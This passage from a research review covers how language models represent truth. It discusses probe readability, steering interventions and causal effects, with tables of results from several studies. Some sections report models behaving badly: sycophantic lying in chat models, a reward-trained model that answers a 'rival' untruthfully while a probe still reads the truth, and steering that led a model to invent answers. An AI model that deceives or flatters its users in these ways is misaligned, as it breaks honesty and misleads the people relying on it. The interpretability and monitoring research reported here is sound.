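They then tested Llama-3-8B on statements about the languages people speak. The model gave the correct answer in the next statement about 4.6 times less probability after two false statements than after two true ones. Its predictions depend on the truth of earlier statements, as the account requires.

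Finally, they examined published checkpoints saved during the training of Pythia-6.9B. Each input joined four statements, and the probe's task was to classify the context before the last statement as true or false.

| Training step | Facts completed correctly | AUROC of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.467 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.587 |
| 10,000 | 54.7% | 0.667 |
| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.754 |
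| 60,000 | 77.2% | 0.802 |
| 100,000 | 83.5% | 0.818 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.831 |

The probe got better at detecting truth throughout the model's training. It was already improving while the model was still learning facts, so the two phases overlapped, perhaps because real training text keeps introducing new facts. The measurements are noisy, since the probe scored 0.383 on the untrained model, when it should have scored about 0.5.

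In Pythia, Ravfogel and colleagues found that the separation built up gradually over many layers, with no sign that layer normalisation creates it. There is therefore fairly good evidence that false context changes predictions and that truth becomes readable during pretraining, but the one-layer mechanism demonstrates only that a truth direction can arise.

### What assistant training changes

Ying and colleagues compared base models with their chat versions. They fitted probes on four of their five truth types (all but ethical) and tested the probes on sycophantic lying.

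| Model | AUROC on sycophantic lying, base | AUROC on sycophantic lying, chat |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 70B | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Llama, 8B | 0.74 | 0.59 |

The directions of the two kinds of probe were also more similar in the base models. Ying and colleagues conclude that assistant training moves sycophancy away from other kinds of falsehood, and suggest this may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. The effect is less robust in Qwen2.5, where the 7 and 14 billion parameter models showed it only when the probes were regularised more strongly. 0.74 is still too low for a reliable detector, so even the base models do not represent sycophancy and other kinds of falsehood as the same thing.

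Assistant training can also make factual truth more prominent. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, the label-free axis scored 0.10 higher in the chat version of Gemma-2-2b than in the base version, while the labelled probe barely changed. Truth was about equally readable in both versions, but in the chat version it lay much closer to the direction along which pair differences vary most. The axis's gain was only 0.01 in Qwen2.5-3B, so the size of the effect depends on the model or the training recipe.

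Several results often cited as facts about pretrained models come from chat versions, including the main results of Azizian and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and Ying and colleagues. When a truth direction in such a model fails to transfer to sycophancy, assistant training may be part of the reason. The LLaMA-2 plots of Marks and Tegmark and the curves of Wu and Wei describe pretrained models, but the variance shares that Poulis and colleagues published come from chat versions. If assistant training affected Llama-3.1-8B as it did Gemma-2-2b, the pretrained version's share for plain cities statements would be lower than the 17 per cent they measured.

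## Whether models use the directions that probes find

A probe shows that a researcher can read truth from an activation, but not that the model's later layers use it. Some changes to an activation strongly affect what those layers compute, while others have no effect. In the invented example below, an activation has three numbers, and the later layers multiply the third by 20 to get a verdict. A positive verdict means "true".

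| | Value | Share of variance | AUROC for truth | Change in verdict from adding 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first number | ±10, depending on the topic | 99% | 0.5 | 0 |
| second number | +1 if true, −1 if false | 1% | 1 | 0 |
| third number | +0.1 if true, −0.1 if false | 0.01% | 1 | 20 |

The first number is the most prominent, and a probe can read truth perfectly from the second, but neither affects the verdict.

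To find out which directions a model uses, researchers add a vector to the activation partway through the network, or remove the activation's component along a direction, and then run the remaining layers. In the example, the average true statement differs from the average false one by (0, 2, 0.2). Adding this vector to a false statement changes the verdict from −2 to +2, even though 99 per cent of the vector's squared length comes from the second number, which doesn't affect the verdict. A successful intervention therefore shows only that the model uses at least part of the direction.

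### The normalised indirect effect

Marks and Tegmark had LLaMA-2 label Spanish translations as TRUE or FALSE, after two labelled examples. They added a probe's direction to the activations of false statements, or subtracted it from those of true ones. They did this at the end of the statement, in the layers where swapping activations had changed the model's label. Writing D for the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE), the normalised indirect effect for false statements is

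(D for shifted false statements − D for false statements) ÷ (D for true statements − D for false statements).

For true statements, the two groups change places. An effect of 0 means the model's verdict did not change. An effect of 1 means the model called false statements true as confidently as it does true ones, or the reverse.

Suppose, using invented figures, that D averages 0.6 for true translations and −0.4 for false ones. In the 13B model, the mass-mean direction from the cities dataset had an effect of 0.77 on false statements, which would raise their average D from −0.4 to 0.37. The logistic regression direction had an effect of 0.13, which would raise it only to −0.27, so the model would still lean towards FALSE. But the two probes classified the translations with very similar accuracy.

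| Training data | Probe | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cities | regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| cities | mass-mean | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| cities and neg_cities | regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| cities and neg_cities | mass-mean | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| cities and neg_cities | CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
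| larger_than | regression | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| larger_than | mass-mean | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| larger_than and smaller_than | regression | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| larger_than and smaller_than | mass-mean | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| larger_than and smaller_than | CCS | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.57 | 1.02 |
| likely | regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| likely | mass-mean | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

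Mass-mean directions affected the 13B model's verdict clearly more than the other directions did, but the difference was much smaller in the 70B model. The directions CCS found in the 13B model classified well but affected the verdict much less than the mass-mean ones.

Part of the gap probably comes from the length of the added vectors. Marks and Tegmark scaled each vector so that adding it to the average false statement's representation would give the same probe score as the average true statement's. The added vector is therefore the component, along the probe's direction, of the difference between the two averages. This is the full difference for a mass-mean probe and a shorter vector for any other probe. For example, a regression direction 60 degrees from the mass-mean direction gets a vector half as long.

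When activations are moved the same distance along each direction, difference-of-means directions still affect the output more than linear probe directions, though the gap is smaller. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, tested 50 concepts in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models' output was 26 per cent more sensitive to movement along difference-of-means directions than along linear probe directions.

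The mass-mean direction is not the best choice for every task. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad shifted the activation before the answer appears, for example after "The city of Riga is located in", and checked whether the correct answer gained more probability than random words did. Across 16 models, the mass-mean direction had the weakest effect of the four directions. It scored 0.155 on their scale, which is not comparable with the one above, while TTPD's direction scored 0.411 and the direction from their own three-class probe scored 0.439. TTPD steered well here although it was one of the weaker classifiers.

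Steering a model with a difference of means can even have the opposite of the intended effect. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, studied how Gemma 2-2B-it handles questions about real and invented entities, such as the capital of "Norlandia". The difference of means separated the two kinds of question perfectly. But when they used it to try to make the model refuse questions about invented entities, the model refused less often and made up more answers.

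### Likely text also moves the verdict

The last row of the table casts some doubt on the view that these interventions act on truth. The *likely* dataset has no truth labels, yet its mass-mean direction had effects of 0.70 and 0.54 in the 13B model, not far below those of the directions from *cities*.

Marks and Tegmark suggest that this happens because truth and probability correlate almost perfectly in the test set. That explains the result only if the model uses likelihood to classify the translations, which is plausible but untested. Negated translations would test this, because the likely ones are mostly false. If the model uses likelihood to classify them, adding the vector should shift its output towards FALSE. If the output still shifted towards TRUE, the vector would be affecting something else, such as a general tendency to output TRUE.

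The likelihood direction may work differently from the truth directions. In the table, every mass-mean truth direction was better at turning true into false than the reverse in both models, whereas the likelihood direction was better at turning false into true. Marks and Tegmark list the likelihood direction's success among their open questions.

Their table also has no row for random vectors of the same length, which would show how much any push of that size changes the verdict. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), a later paper, includes this control. In Qwen2-7B, a learned direction for correctness had a total effect of 9.1 percentage points, measured between the strongest pushes each way along it. A random direction and a direction at right angles to the learned one each had an effect of less than 1 point.

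Models also seem to use truth directions internally, before they give any verdict. Schouten and colleagues moved the representation of a premise along a truth direction and checked whether the representation of the following statement moved along it too. They concluded that such directions are a cause of the model's inference from premise to statement, though not necessarily the only one.

### Truth cones

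If many directions can separate true from false, perhaps many can also change a model's verdict. *From Directions to Cones* searched for cones of up to five directions in instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 models. The search adjusted the directions until adding one to a false statement produced "Yes", removing one from a true statement produced "No", and the model's responses to unrelated instructions stayed the same. The study then drew random directions from each cone and counted how many truthful answers became untruthful when it removed those directions.

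| Model | 1 direction | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100% | 100% | 98.6% | 91.2% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98.6% | 45.1% | 67.2% | 78.9% | 65.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.6% | 97.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 100% | 100% | 53.7% | 43.1% | 27.1% |

In the three larger models, almost any direction in a five-dimensional cone controls the answer, which is good evidence that more than one direction can do so. It is weaker evidence about how the models represent truth, because the search selected directions for their ability to change "Yes" and "No" answers. A direction that simply made the model say "Yes" could meet the first two conditions, and the third would not necessarily rule it out.

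The study also reports that only the first direction of each cone overlaps with the difference-of-means direction. In Gemma-2-9B, the first direction's cosine similarity with it is between 0.12 and 0.23, while the other directions' is around a billionth. Unrelated directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so values this close to zero almost certainly come from how the search constructed the cone. They are not evidence that the model represents several independent kinds of truth.

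All of the cones come from simple facts about cities, animals and chemical elements, so they don't show whether broad or narrow directions steer models better.

### Broad against narrow directions

Ying and colleagues compared domain-specific truth directions with a general one in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They added the directions at layer 15 while the model processed 1,024 factual questions, and measured the change in the difference between the log probabilities of the right answer and a wrong answer of the same type. The domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. Ying and colleagues conclude that broad directions may be enough for monitoring a model, but that steering it seems to require narrow ones.

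These effects are very small. A change of 0.05 multiplies the odds of the right answer over the wrong one by about 1.05, and a change of −0.07 multiplies them by about 0.93. The interventions also mostly strengthened answers that were already more likely, and rarely changed which answer was more likely. The test also suits narrow directions, because it consists of factual questions and many of the narrow directions come from factual datasets. The general direction also had to cover sycophancy, and the direction for sycophancy alone did even more harm. Ying and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the general direction is only a sum of narrow ones and the model uses just the narrow ones.

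A less broad truth direction does affect verdicts. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested a general truth direction, t_G, that covers affirmative and negated facts on six topics, but not sycophancy. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to label statements incorrectly. Removing t_G from the model's layer 20 activations at the final token reversed 18.1 per cent of the labels.

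In the LLaMA-2 table, adding neg_cities to the cities training data strengthened the mass-mean direction's effect in the 13B model, but adding smaller_than to larger_than weakened it from 0.71 to 0.26 on false statements. This happened even though the probe trained on both larger_than and smaller_than classified the translations more accurately. Marks and Tegmark found this surprising and did not explain it. Together, these experiments do not show that either kind of direction generally steers better. The result depends on how broad the training data is and on whether the model has to judge a statement or recall an answer.

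### Why a readable direction may do little

Shafran and Geva split the effect of a small push into three factors that multiply together.

| Factor | What it measures |
|---|---|
| capacity | how much the output changes at all when the activation moves along the direction |
| responsiveness | whether the relevant words already have some probability but are not yet certain |
| alignment | whether the change favours the relevant words over others |

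Low capacity reduced the effect by 84 per cent and low responsiveness by 95 per cent, while low alignment could reverse it. Capacity was typically concentrated in 23 to 47 directions, about 1 per cent of the dimensions, and these directions changed with the context. A truth direction fitted on thousands of statements is the same in every context, so it can't match all of these directions.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) studied a model that, after training with rewards, answered every question from a "rival" untruthfully. A linear probe could still read the truth perfectly, but adding the truth direction at small doses, up to 8.6 per cent of the activation's typical length, produced no truthful answers in 1,000 trials per dose. The model's answers may have been unresponsive to these doses because the truthful answer started with almost no probability.

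The effect of removing a direction, unlike that of adding one, also depends on how far the activations extend along it. Tiwari and colleagues showed this with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features out of thousands. Removing a feature that is rarely active may have little effect, even if the feature points exactly along the truth direction, t_G. Removing 16 random features reversed under 1 per cent of the labels, removing the 16 that pointed most nearly along t_G reversed about 6 per cent, and removing 16 chosen for both their direction and how strongly they were active reversed 17.6 per cent.

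### Variance rank against causal effect

The variance along a direction does not by itself reliably show whether a model uses that direction. Quemy (2026), in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, shifted the final-layer activations of GPT-2 small by equal amounts along three sets of eight directions and measured the change in the next-token prediction in nats (0 means no change).

| Directions | Average change in output |
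|---|---|
| most variance | 0.12 |
| random | 0.56 |
| greatest effect on the output | 6.0 |

The directions with the most variance had less effect than random ones. GPT-2 is an extreme case, since two directions account for 90 per cent of its final-layer variance. In the final layers of Pythia-70m and Qwen2.5-0.5B, variance is spread across more directions, and keeping the 32 with the most variance preserved predictions about as well as keeping the 32 with the most influence on the token scores. In *Variance Is Not Importance*, Salfati (2026) compared the 128 directions of greatest variance in Mistral 7B with the 128 that best predicted its final layer, and found a 4 per cent overlap, compared with about 3 per cent expected by chance.

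These comparisons don't concern truth, but they show that a direction can rank high in variance without having a large causal effect. Ranking directions by variance, by how easily a probe can read them, or by causal effect gives three different orderings, and few studies of truth measure all three on one model.

| Study | Variance rank | Readability | Causal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and Tegmark | plots for LLaMA-2-13B and 70B | same models | same models |
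| Ying and colleagues | a plot for Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.3-70B and smaller models | Llama-3.1-8B |
| Tiwari and colleagues | not reported | Gemma-2-9B | same model |
| Quemy | six models | not about truth | GPT-2 small |

The oldest of these studies comes closest, but its plots don't show how much variance each component explains, and the directions that changed the verdict came from the probes rather than the principal components. Pushing activations along each leading component in turn would show whether the model uses the direction that a label-free search returns, but none of these studies does this.
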